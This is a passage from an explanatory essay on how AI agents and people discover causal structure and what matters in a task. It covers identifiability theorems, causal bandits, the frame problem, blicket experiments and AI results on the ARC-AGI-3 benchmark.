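When the variables are yes-or-no, a method can recover the graph almost perfectly in simulations. Zhang and colleagues generated data from graphs with five hidden variables and counted the arrows their method got wrong, including those from hidden variables to readings. With 1,000 samples, it averaged between 0.4 and 1.4 errors, against about 23 for an earlier method from 2021. With 10,000 samples, it made none, while the earlier method still made about 22. Larger graphs with less informative readings were harder. With 13 hidden variables, 81 arrows and 7,000 samples, the method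 averaged one error with continuous readings and 14 with yes-or-no readings.

The researchers also tested the method on simulated images of a seesaw. Two balls on a tray make a third ball more likely to rise, which can reveal a fourth ball behind it. From 10,000 images, each reduced to 256 black or white pixels, the method recovered the correct graph. But the researchers gave it the number of variables, and each ball stayed near its own place in the picture, which fits the method's conditions much better than a crate moving around a room.

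Zhang and colleagues applied the method to real data on how long 620 American pupils spent on each of 29 mathematics items. It arranged three of the seven skills in the order knowing, applying, reasoning, which they consider plausible. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows the true graph and the test's designers had already specified which items measure which skills.

Results are much worse on realistic video. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) used CausalVerse, a synthetic benchmark that includes the true variables, and varied the training task while keeping the causal constraints fixed. One score, the mean correlation coefficient, measures how well individual learned variables match individual true ones. Another, R², measures how much of the variation in the true variables the learned ones explain. A perfect score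 on either is 1.

| | Hidden variables | Mean correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot videos | 57 | 0.08 to 0.36 | 0.69 to 0.92 |
| Images of a ball on a slope | 7 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.88 to 0.94 |

The gap between the scores suggests that the learned variables contain most of the information but mix the true variables together. The false pair from the crate and the radio does the same. Each false number has a correlation of about 0.7 with the crate's position, but the two together determine it exactly.

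The best task in both settings was contrastive learning, which trains a model to pick out the matching item from a set of candidates. Filling in hidden parts of the input was among the worst. The theorems don't predict this difference, because they describe models that fit unlimited data perfectly. Li and colleagues conclude that designing better causal constraints is not enough.

### Can the agent check the assumptions?

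Under each theorem, a model that fits the data is right if the world meets certain conditions. The robot sees only the data, so it seems unable to check those conditions, and a good fit doesn't show that they hold. Gresele and colleagues point out that the Darmois construction produces independent components even when the true causes were not independent, so a robot that assumed independence would find it either way.

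One approach is to choose assumptions with a physical justification. Gresele and colleagues consider microphones recording several speakers in a room. The speakers presumably didn't choose their positions to suit the microphones or one another, so each should affect the recordings in their own way. The researchers turn this into a condition on the mixing function and show that it excludes many false solutions, including a large class of those from the Darmois construction. But a speaker who leans towards the microphone violates the assumption, and the recording alone may not show it. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) also restricts only the mixing function, and proves that passive data are enough under its restriction.

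Ng and colleagues instead try to assume less about the interventions. They note that their conditions on change hold almost surely if the noise levels and the causal functions vary at random between sessions. This helps in a laboratory where many things vary, but not with a robot whose hatch behaves the same way in every session. They also still assume that the noise is bell-shaped.

Some assumptions can be checked, at least partly, against the data. In the model of Lee and colleagues, freezing a variable reduces the number of independent ways in which the images vary, so if that number never falls, the robot can infer that nothing was frozen. Zhang and colleagues can check whether the links their method found meet the theorem's conditions, as they did for the seesaw, but the method found those links by assuming that its model was correct.

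An agent that can act can also predict what will happen under conditions it hasn't tried. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies when two models that agree on every observed condition must also agree on a new one. It uses the ratio of how likely each hidden state is under a given condition to how likely it is under a baseline. The two models agree on the new condition exactly when the translation between their hidden variables preserves this ratio under that condition too. If the sorting robot's model makes a definite prediction for an untried combination of commands and the camera shows something else, at least one assumption is wrong. A correct prediction is weaker evidence, since a model with mixed variables might have made it too.

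## How much of the world must an agent model in order to act well?

Recovering every variable and arrow in a causal graph takes a lot of data, so it matters whether an agent needs them all. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that many readers took to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the theorem proves much less, because the "model" could be a rule to take the same action in every situation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that robots could act intelligently by reacting to what they sense. Newer theorems partly support both views. Some show that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned a model of its world, and others show that an agent can learn to choose well from only part of the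 causal graph.

### A causal graph from an agent's choices

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that must keep choosing well after something in its world changes. The agent knows what changed but gets no practice under the new conditions. Its regret is how much less reward it can expect from its choice than from the best choice. They prove that if the regret is zero after every change of a certain kind, an observer can work out the causal graph and its probabilities from the agent's choices. The observer must already know what the variables are and how the reward depends on them.

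The crate and the lamp with the loose connection match 90% of the time. Suppose the robot can see neither, and earns a reward of 1 for saying correctly whether the lamp is lit. The observer announces a lottery in which someone will force a crate into place with probability q, and will otherwise force the lamp off.

If the crate affects the lamp, the lamp will be lit with probability 0.9q. The robot should answer "dark" while this is below one half and "lit" once it is above, so its answer changes when q passes 5/9. The observer sees only the value of q at which the answer changes, and divides one half by it to recover the 90%. If the lamp affects the crate instead, forcing a crate into place leaves the lamp lit half the time, so the probability is 0.5q and the robot has no reason to answer "lit" until q reaches 1. The observer can therefore tell from the robot's answers whether the crate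 affects the lamp, without looking at either.

The observer learns less precisely from an imperfect robot. If the robot's regret can be as high as 0.1, it may change its answer anywhere between 0.50 and 0.61, so the observer can only narrow the true value of 90% to between 82% and 100%. Richens and Everitt prove that for small regrets the observer's error grows in proportion to the regret, and that the observer may miss weak causal links.

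The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent copes with every change that sets a variable or relabels its values (such as swapping "lit" and "dark"), and with every lottery over such changes.
- The best choice depends on the state of the world.
- The agent's choice doesn't affect the variables that determine the reward. This is true of a prediction but not of the sorting robot's commands, though Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended.
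- The world isn't finely tuned. For example, a variable might change how widely the reward varies but never its average, and then the agent's choices would not reveal it.

Coping with every change is a demanding requirement. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment. To keep making good decisions without experimenting, the doctor must know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. Real doctors can do this for some treatments but not others. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with only some changes to have learned part of the graph, but the theorem doesn't establish how large a part. Even the full result covers only variables that affect the reward, so an agent could meet all its conditions and know nothing about the radio.

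### Probabilities from an agent's goals

Richens and colleagues vary the agent's goals and keep the world fixed. They assume that the world has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every goal up to some depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

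Suppose an observer wants to find out how often a jammed hatch clears in one step while the robot holds a crate and waits by pressing command 2. The true figure is 30%. (Leave the radio and the animal out of the state.) The observer gives the robot an either-or goal: press command 1 first and then see the hatch clear on at most k of 10 such waits, or press command 3 first and then see it clear on more than k. The opening command serves only to commit the robot to one of the two outcomes. The robot has no influence over the count, so its best opening depends on the odds:

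| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | command 3 |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | command 3 |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | command 3 |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | command 1 |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | command 1 |

The robot switches at k = 3, so the observer estimates the probability as 3/10. This works even if the robot is not very good. At k = 2, the wrong opening would cut its chance of success from 62% to 38%, a loss of more than a third, and in the other rows a mistake loses an even larger share. Any robot with a failure rate below 0.37 therefore has to switch in the same place. Ten waits give only a rough estimate, though, because a true probability of 33% would produce the same switch.

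If P is the true probability and n the depth of the goal, Richens and colleagues prove that:

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each wait adds two steps to the goal and the opening adds one, so 100 waits make a goal of depth 201. With P at 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most √(0.42 / 180), or about 0.048. The other entries follow in the same way:

| Waits | Goal depth | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.5 | Failure rate 0.9 |
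|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.048 | 0.065 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

An agent that fails often can still reveal an accurate model if its goals are long enough, but that model may miss rare events. If the hatch jams on one step in 1,000, then for goals of depth 201 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound on the error in the estimated probability of a jam is 0.0033, more than three times the probability itself. The agent could treat jams as impossible and still meet the standard.

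Agents that pursue only immediate goals don't need such a model. If the robot only has to get rid of the crate in the next step, it must know that command 4 is the most likely to work, but not whether it works 60% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that no one can infer anything definite about these probabilities from the choices of a perfect agent with one-step goals.

They also trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formula guaranteed nothing about them. The average error in the extracted probabilities still fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth of the goals that the agents could handle.

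In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a similar result for agents that do well only on average and may choose at random. Suppose one bet succeeds 70% of the time and the alternative 30%. A robot that picks the worse bet with probability w loses a fraction 0.57w of its best possible success rate, so if it loses only 10%, it picks the worse bet at most 17.5% of the time. Nayebi also shows that agents that see only part of the state must keep a memory that separates histories with different prospects. For example, if the robot's hatch sensor failed and jams tended to persist, the robot would have to remember whether the last crate went through.

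None of this shows that the agent plans with a model. A huge list that paired every goal and history with the right command would also pass the test, because an observer could extract the probabilities from it. Richens and colleagues accept that they have proved only that the policy contains the information. The goals in their proof are also bets on how often something will happen, so it is not very surprising that an agent that bets well must know the odds. Richens and colleagues think other sets of simple tasks would work too, but they have not yet identified them.

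### Which variables are worth setting?

In a bandit problem, the agent picks one option per round and receives a reward, and nothing carries over to the next round. In a causal bandit, each option is an intervention that sets some of the variables and leaves the rest to follow from the causal graph. If there are twenty yes-or-no variables and the agent can switch each one on, switch it off or leave it alone, it has 3²⁰ options, or about 3.5 billion.

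Most of these are not worth trying. If the variables have no hidden common causes, the agent only needs to set the direct causes of the reward. *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2024) gives a small example of how this can fail when there are hidden causes. In the sorting room, the hidden cause would be a timer that the robot can't see. A flap opens if exactly one of a lever and the timer is on. The robot earns 1 if either the flap is open or the timer is on, but not both.

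| Lever | Timer | Flap | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | open | 1 |
| on | on | shut | 1 |
| off | off | shut | 0 |
| off | on | open | 0 |

Switching the lever on always earns 1. If the timer is on half the time, forcing the flap open or shut earns 1 only half the time, even though the flap, not the lever, is the direct cause. Forcing the flap destroys the information it carries about the timer.

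Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim worked out in 2018 which sets of variables could be the best ones to set, given the graph. Their procedure considers only variables that affect the reward, directly or through others:

1. Start a group that contains only the reward.
2. Add every variable that shares a hidden cause with a member of the group, and everything that the members affect. Repeat until the group stops growing.
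3. Take the direct causes of the group that lie outside it. They form a possibly optimal set.
4. Repeat the procedure with some variables held fixed, which removes all the arrows into them, including those from hidden causes.

In the example, the group starts with the pay and expands to include the flap, and the lever is the only direct cause outside it. With the flap held fixed, the group contains only the pay, and the flap is its direct cause. The possibly optimal sets are therefore the lever alone and the flap alone, which reduces the nine options to four. Setting both is pointless because the lever has no effect on the pay once the flap is fixed. Leaving both alone can't beat the better of the lever's two settings, because it yields a weighted average of the pay from those two settings.

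### Learning only part of the graph

The procedure needs a causal graph, which the agent may not have. Elahi and colleagues prove that the agent does not need to learn all of it. One of their graphs has three variables besides the reward, and five sets of variables could be the best ones to set, counting the empty set. An agent that overlooks the hidden cause shared by the second variable and the reward finds only three of these sets. If the best set is one of the two it misses, it loses some reward in every round. But an agent that overlooks the hidden cause shared by the first and third variables still finds all five.

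Their algorithm first sets each variable in turn to see whether the reward changes, and drops those with no effect. It then learns the arrows among the rest. To look for hidden causes, it compares what follows when a variable takes some value by itself with what follows when the agent sets it to that value. It has to run this test on the reward paired with each variable that affects it, but only on some of the other pairs. With ten such variables, it runs 10 to 55 tests, depending on the graph. The algorithm then runs a standard bandit method on the possibly optimal sets. Once it has found the right sets, its total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, which researchers call no-regret learning.

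The number of possibly optimal sets can still grow exponentially, and the guarantee holds only if every causal effect exceeds a minimum size that the agent knows. The simulations also ran for about a hundred million rounds, far more than a physical robot could complete before wearing out.

An agent may not need to know what causes its reward. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* describes worlds in which finding out wastes reward. For example, a robot might face four switches that are off unless something turns them on, and it can set two per round. Turning on switches 1 and 2 also turns on 3 and 4, and the robot earns 1. Every other choice earns nothing. Once the robot finds the winning pair, it can keep using it, but all four switches are then on, so it can't tell which of them the reward depends on. To find out, it would have to try other pairs and lose a reward each time.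 The paper proves that in such worlds, an agent that identifies the causes as fast as possible loses a fixed amount per round on average. In experiments, algorithms that skipped the identification cut total regret by a factor of up to 20. The conflict is weaker if the switches sometimes flip by themselves, because the robot then learns about them without giving up reward.

### Why both can be right

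The two groups of theorems make different demands on the agent. The bandit agent has one reward, an unchanging world, and many rounds to recover from mistakes, whereas the agents in the world-model theorems must get things right without practice when the goal or the world is new.

| What the agent must do well | What it must have learned |
|---|---|
| reach goals one step away | which action is most likely to work |
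| earn one reward in a stable world, with practice | which of the options worth trying is best |
| reach many multi-step goals in a stable world | how likely each action is to lead to each state |
| earn one reward after any change to the world, without practice | the causal graph of everything that affects the reward |

An agent can know how likely each action is to lead to each state without knowing every causal link in the world. For example, a robot that knows that command 1 brings a crate and lights the lamp can plan any sequence of commands without knowing whether the crate lights the lamp. It needs to know this when something other than its commands interferes, such as when the bulb burns out and it has to predict whether crates will still come. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed worlds takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

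Neither kind of agent needs to model everything about the world. Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish predictions about actions from counterfactual questions, such as whether braking hard prevented an accident. Suppose two commands each work half the time. They may always work on the same occasions, or always on opposite ones. Each command's probability of working is the same in both cases, so a robot could plan perfectly without knowing whether the other command would have worked when this one failed. Nayebi proves that even perfect performance on the goals in question does not determine the answers to such counterfactual questions.

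An agent with more goals must model more of the world. Value equivalence allows the sorting robot to ignore the animal as long as only deliveries count. If the robot also had to carry out requests such as "have a crate with an animal in reach while the radio is playing", it would have to learn how often animals arrive and how the radio behaves. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) gives a corresponding criterion for agents with several rewards. A set of variables contains nothing superfluous if each of them can still affect at least one reward after the agent has fixed them all. With one reward, there was no point in setting both the lever and the flap, but there would be if the lever also raised the electricity bill and a low bill were a second reward.

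Nayebi sums this up by saying that good performance selects for the structure that the tasks test. So an engineer can't infer from a long record of successful deliveries that the robot has learned anything about animals. The engineer would have to test it on tasks in which animals matter.

### The frame problem

Each of these theorems begins with a list of states or variables. Philosophers have long doubted that an agent in the real world could have such a list, or go through it in time to act. This doubt grew out of the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969.

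In its narrow form, this is a problem about logic. Suppose an engineer writes down, as logical statements, that command 2 closes the gripper and that a crate is within reach. These statements don't imply that the crate will still be within reach after command 2, because they don't rule out that the command also removes crates. The engineer could add a statement for every feature that each command doesn't change. With four commands and six features, there are 24 pairs to check, and with a thousand of each there are a million.

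Raymond Reiter showed in 1991 how to describe both what actions change and what they leave alone with one rule per feature. For example, the gripper is closed after a command if the command was 2, or if the gripper was already closed and the command was neither 3 nor a 4 that released a crate. Any other command leaves the gripper as it was. Many logicians think methods like this one have more or less solved the narrow version of the frame problem. The problem doesn't arise in a Markov decision process, because the transition function specifies the whole result of every action, including what stays the same.

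The broad form concerns relevance. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon and comes out too. The designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They teach a third robot to tell relevant side effects from irrelevant ones, but its bomb goes off while it sits outside the room, listing thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore.

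Jerry Fodor argued in the 1980s that no shortcut would work in general, because almost anything an agent believes could bear on almost anything else. He also pointed out that the difficulty depends on what counts as a property. In his example, a particle is a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is switched on, so switching it on changes every particle in the universe. An agent that kept track of fridgeons would never finish updating its beliefs, and it isn't easy to state a rule that excludes them and keeps everything useful.

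### Can an algorithm find what is relevant?

In *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), Johannes Jaeger, Anna Riedl and colleagues argue that no algorithm could fully capture how living things find out what is relevant. An algorithm works in a "small world", where someone has already defined the problem and its terms, whereas organisms live in a large world, where problems come undefined and no complete list of possibly relevant things exists. An organism therefore has to turn its situation into a definite problem before any rule can apply. An algorithm for doing this would need its own prior definitions, which would require a further algorithm, and so on without end. They conclude that organisms, from bacteria to humans, find out what is relevant by something other than computation. They attribute this ability to an organism's need to keep itself alive, which gives it a stake in what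 happens.

The regress seems to be the weakest step in the argument. An algorithm needs a fixed format for its inputs, but a format specifies much less than a fixed list of features does. Pierce and Kuipers's learner worked out that some of its readings belonged together without being told what they meant. An image of 64 by 64 black or white pixels can show 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ different patterns, and the format doesn't determine which of them count as crates. Animals also start with a fixed set of nerve endings, so anyone who uses the regress to rule out machines needs a further reason not to rule out animals.

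The need to stay alive may be such a reason, but it concerns where goals come from. The hatch matters for delivering crates no matter who chose that goal or whether the robot cares about it. Even if Jaeger and colleagues are right that machines have only borrowed goals, relevance to those goals could still be computable.

In a stricter sense, a question is "not computable" if it has a definite answer but no algorithm gets it right in every case. Exact relevance is uncomputable in this sense if the world can contain arbitrary programs. Suppose a computer controls the hatch and jams it permanently if its program ever stops. Whether the hatch is worth watching depends on whether the program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. But nobody has shown that people or bacteria can decide it either. The robot hardly needs to decide it, because it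 can look at the hatch before each push.

### Good enough relevance

Dennett's robots fail because they try to settle what is relevant before they act. An agent that can tolerate some mistakes has an easier problem. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, argue that people get by with "good-enough" causal models, and that in complex settings machine learning researchers should worry less about guaranteeing that they find the true model. They compare two explanations of a broken vase, one based on how the energy of the impact spread cracks through the material and the other on the cat knocking it off the shelf. The second leaves out nearly all the physics but is more useful for deciding where to put the next vase.

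This works because people start with expectations that suit their surroundings. Lange and Kording list several, among them that causes come before their effects, that similar objects behave in similar ways, and that most events have only a few causes. The last expectation greatly narrows the search, because only 211 of the million or so subsets of twenty features have at most two members. An agent that looks for at most two causes could find the pair of wall switches that a one-at-a-time search misses, but it would miss any effect that needed three. The expectations can also mislead. Lange and Kording note that people sometimes see causes that aren't there because it gives them a workable story.

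Evolution gave people expectations about what matters, and training can give a machine something similar. A language model that reads Dennett's story will usually notice the bomb on the wagon without first considering the walls, though the story may have been in its training data. Evolution also produced ways of picking out what matters by keeping the variants that worked, without anyone defining the problem first. A computer can run that kind of search, but it is an open question whether it could produce as much novelty as life has.

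Jaeger and colleagues have a point about the theorems, because Richens and colleagues assume a finite set of states that never changes. Their proof therefore doesn't cover a robot that meets a kind of object it has no variable for. They acknowledge that an agent that can't learn a good model in advance will have to keep learning as it acts. Lange and Kording describe people doing this by making up a new causal model on the spot and testing it. Finding out how well machines can do the same requires experiments, such as tests on unfamiliar games.

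## How well do people and current AI agents discover what matters?

People often work out which features matter after a few trials, long before they could have learned the probabilities. Psychologists have studied how people do this, using tasks small enough for a mathematical model to predict each choice.

### Which dimension predicts the reward?

In an experiment that Yael Niv and colleagues published in 2015, players repeatedly chose one of three pictures, each with a colour, a shape and a pattern. There were three colours, three shapes and three patterns, and each of the nine features appeared in exactly one picture. In every game, one feature was the target. Players won 75% of the time when they chose the picture with the target and 25% of the time when they chose either of the others. They knew all this but had to discover the target, which changed from game to game. A player who chose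 at random would win on about 42% of trials.

Suppose a player chooses a red square with dots and wins. An ideal learner, which applies the rules of probability exactly, would give red, square and dots each a 20% chance of being the target, and the other six features about 7% each. If the player then chooses a red triangle with waves and loses, the chance for red falls to 9%, and the chances for square and dots rise to 26% each.

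The model that best predicted people's choices works differently. It gives each feature a weight w, and a picture's value V is the sum of its three weights. After each choice, which earns a reward r of 1 or 0, the weights change as follows:

w ← w + η(r − V) for the three features of the chosen picture

w ← (1 − d)w for the other six

Here η is the learning rate, and d determines how fast the weights of the other features decay. With η at 0.3, d at 0.5 and all weights starting at zero, the win raises the weights of red, square and dots to 0.3. After the loss, the weight of red falls to 0.21, while the weights of square and dots decay to 0.15. Red therefore has a higher weight than square or dots, although the evidence now favours those two.

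This model predicted people's choices better than both the ideal learner and a learner that kept a separate value for each of the 27 possible pictures. People seem to settle on a few features and gradually forget the rest, which takes less effort than tracking nine probabilities but can leave them stuck on the wrong feature for a while. Brain scans taken during the task suggested that regions of the parietal and frontal cortex that control attention were involved.

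In 2017 Yuan Chang Leong, Niv and colleagues had players choose between options that each combined a face, a landmark and a tool. They used eye movements and brain scans to estimate how much attention a player paid to each of these dimensions on each trial. They then compared four models, in which attention affected the player's choices, learning, both or neither. The model in which attention affected both fitted best.

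In that model, attention scales how much each dimension contributes to an option's value and how much the player learns about that dimension from a surprise. If 80% of a player's attention is on the faces and 10% is on the tools, an unexpected win changes the chosen face's value eight times as much as the chosen tool's. Players also paid more attention to dimensions in which they had found a valuable feature. This feedback between attention and learning speeds up learning when the player is looking at the right dimension, but slows down the discovery of the mistake when the player is looking at the wrong one.

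### The blicket machine

Players in these experiments knew that a single feature was the target. In other studies, people also had to discover what kind of rule applied. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced a machine in 2000 that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called "blickets", are on top of it. Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues used such a machine in 2014 to compare four- and five-year-olds with adults. Some participants first saw this evidence:

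| On the machine | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it light up? | no | no | no | no | yes | no |

This suggests that the machine needs two blickets at once, and that A and C are blickets. The participants then saw new blocks. D alone did nothing in three attempts, and E did nothing either, but D and F together lit the machine twice. If one blicket is enough, D can't be a blicket, because it failed alone, but if the machine needs two, D and F are both blickets.

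The children tended to say that D was a blicket, while adults who had seen the same evidence tended to say that it wasn't, as if one blicket were enough to light the machine. When the earlier blocks had instead lit the machine one at a time, both groups singled out F. In a 2017 follow-up with school-age children and adolescents, Gopnik and colleagues found that willingness to adopt the unusual rule declined with age.

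Different starting expectations could produce this result. Suppose two people believe that the machine gives the wrong response one time in ten, and that each block has an even chance of being a blicket. The six events in the table are about 11 times as likely if the machine needs two blickets as if it needs one. If the first person began with no preference between the rules, they would end up 92% sure that the machine needs two. If the second began 95% sure that one is enough, they would still favour that rule, by 64% to 36%.

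Adults expect causes to work one at a time, and they are usually right, though this expectation fails in cases like the two wall switches. So the children's advantage doesn't mean they reason better in general.

Language models resemble the adults. In 2025 Anthony GX-Chen, Kenneth Marino and colleagues had models explore a text version of the blicket task. The models reliably discovered rules in which one object was enough, but struggled with rules that required several, even when the evidence for these was as strong or stronger. This held across model families, sizes and prompt wordings, and performance fell as the researchers added objects. The models' answers followed the pattern of adults, not children, perhaps because the models had learned from text that adults wrote. The researchers reduced the bias by having a model propose many rules and then eliminate those the evidence contradicted.

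Newer models are much better at discovering hidden rules. DiG-bench, released in August 2026, has 70 text games in which a player must discover how the game works and how to win. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, won 25.7% of the games, and Claude Opus 5, released in July, won 71.4%. At least one person solved each game on a first attempt. DiG-bench doesn't isolate the preference for single causes, so it can't show whether the newer models still have it.

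### Games without instructions

The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a set of 135 small video games designed for people and AI agents. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and has up to seven actions: five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or what the goal is. In the standard prompt, a model is told only that it is playing a game and should win. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the earlier ones introduced.

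The designers assumed that players would bring some basic expectations, for example that objects persist, collide and fall, and that some objects pursue goals. They avoided words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". People rely heavily on expectations like these. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues altered the graphics of a simple video game so that players' usual assumptions about what things were no longer held, and the time people needed to finish it rose from about two minutes to more than twenty.

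The score measures how many actions a player needs, including those spent exploring. If a is the agent's number of actions on a level and h the human baseline, then:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Squaring the ratio penalises blind searching. With a baseline of 10 actions, the scores are:

| Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|
| 8 | 115% (the cap) |
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |

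Official runs stop at five times the baseline. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that cleared only the first three of six levels at human speed would score 6/21, or 29%.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. So the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that each game can be solved by some ordinary people, not that a typical person can solve them all. The baseline is a median among the players who completed the level, so it leaves out those who gave up.

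### How the early models failed

The Foundation tested four leading models at launch in March 2026, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model could get about the same score by clearing the first level of one out of every ten six-level games at human speed, and nothing else.

Simpler programs had already done better on a few preview games in 2025. StochasticGoose, which won a preview competition, scored 12.58% with a neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. These predictions helped it find what it could control, but it relied on search to find a winning sequence by chance. The score isn't directly comparable, because the preview used only three hidden games.

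ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded runs from the spring of 2026 to find out what went wrong. The most common failure was learning what an action did without learning why it mattered. In a game with a container of paint, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed by step 4 that one action rotated the container, and by step 6 that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to rotate the container and then dip it to reproduce the target pattern. The sorting robot would have the same problem if it knew that command 2 closes the gripper and command 4 swings the arm, but not that it has to grip a crate before swinging.

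The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching a key to a goal as Breakout, and used its actions to test ideas from Breakout. People's expectations can mislead them in the same way, but the models often drew analogies to a specific game when a general idea, such as "this object blocks that one", would have been more useful.

Winning a level could reinforce a false belief. In one game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required matching shapes and pushing things, but the model stuck to its theory and never recovered. A reward shows that something in a sequence of actions worked, but not which features the success depended on.

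According to ARC Prize, Opus 4.7 quickly compressed what it saw into a theory, which was often false, while GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but didn't commit to any of them. In the game with mirrored movement, for example, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. These diagnoses depend partly on what the models wrote about their play, and ARC Prize had to run GPT-5.5 in a separate test mode that prompted it for more explanation.

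### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on 9 July and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. By then a dispute had begun over the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and returns its actions. The standard harness keeps what a model writes in its replies but discards its internal reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a much higher score for GPT-5.6 Sol when the model kept its reasoning and summarised old context instead of losing it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for every company so that the scores are comparable.

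From September, ARC Prize reported both kinds of score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the figures for OpenAI's new model, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports those that the Foundation released on 4 December:

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
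| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's list of results. The list doesn't name the harness used, but it can't have been the standard one.

The gap between the columns also involves judging relevance, because under the standard harness a model has to choose which conclusions to write down after each action, without information about what later levels will require. If it leaves out a conclusion that turns out to matter, it has to rediscover it. Under these conditions, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at the "low" reasoning setting and 62.7% at the maximum. When it could keep its reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

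Running Astra on the 55 test games at its best setting cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted. But in the harness that kept its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep exploring more efficiently than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games.

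Smaller systems have improved as well. Tufa Labs scored 72.56% to win the 2026 competition for ARC-AGI-3, in which agents must run offline on limited hardware. According to ARC Prize, it had already won a prize in June with a small open model that played by writing and running Python. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents test guesses about a game with short bursts of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The model's weights don't change while it plays, so everything it learns about a game is in its context and those files.

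It is harder to say how much of this progress comes from better discovery rather than practice on similar games. The 55 test games aren't public, but Astra's training data runs to April 2026, after the benchmark's release, and a developer could generate thousands of similar games to train on. The Foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. A Gemini 3 model used those puzzles' colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Still, each test game has its own rules, which a model can't have learned by practising on other games.

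### Astra's notes

Astra's notes show what it treated as relevant. In a game with adjustable mechanisms, it recorded the level, a rotation setting, and each mechanism's colour number and length. These few numbers replaced a picture of 4,096 cells, so the notes work as a state abstraction that Astra devised while playing.

Another note listed the controls. In it, "rotate=(49,18)" meant that clicking the cell at those coordinates rotated something. A plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", listed changes to two mechanisms in order. In a different game, the notes recorded the turn number, where the player was, which way it faced and whether it was carrying anything. A sorting robot could keep similar notes about its arm and gripper.

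Earlier models also took notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and dense. These notes are more direct evidence of a world model than the theorems about capable agents, which prove only that an observer could extract a model from an agent's choices. Most of Astra's reasoning is hidden, though, so the notes don't show everything it relied on.

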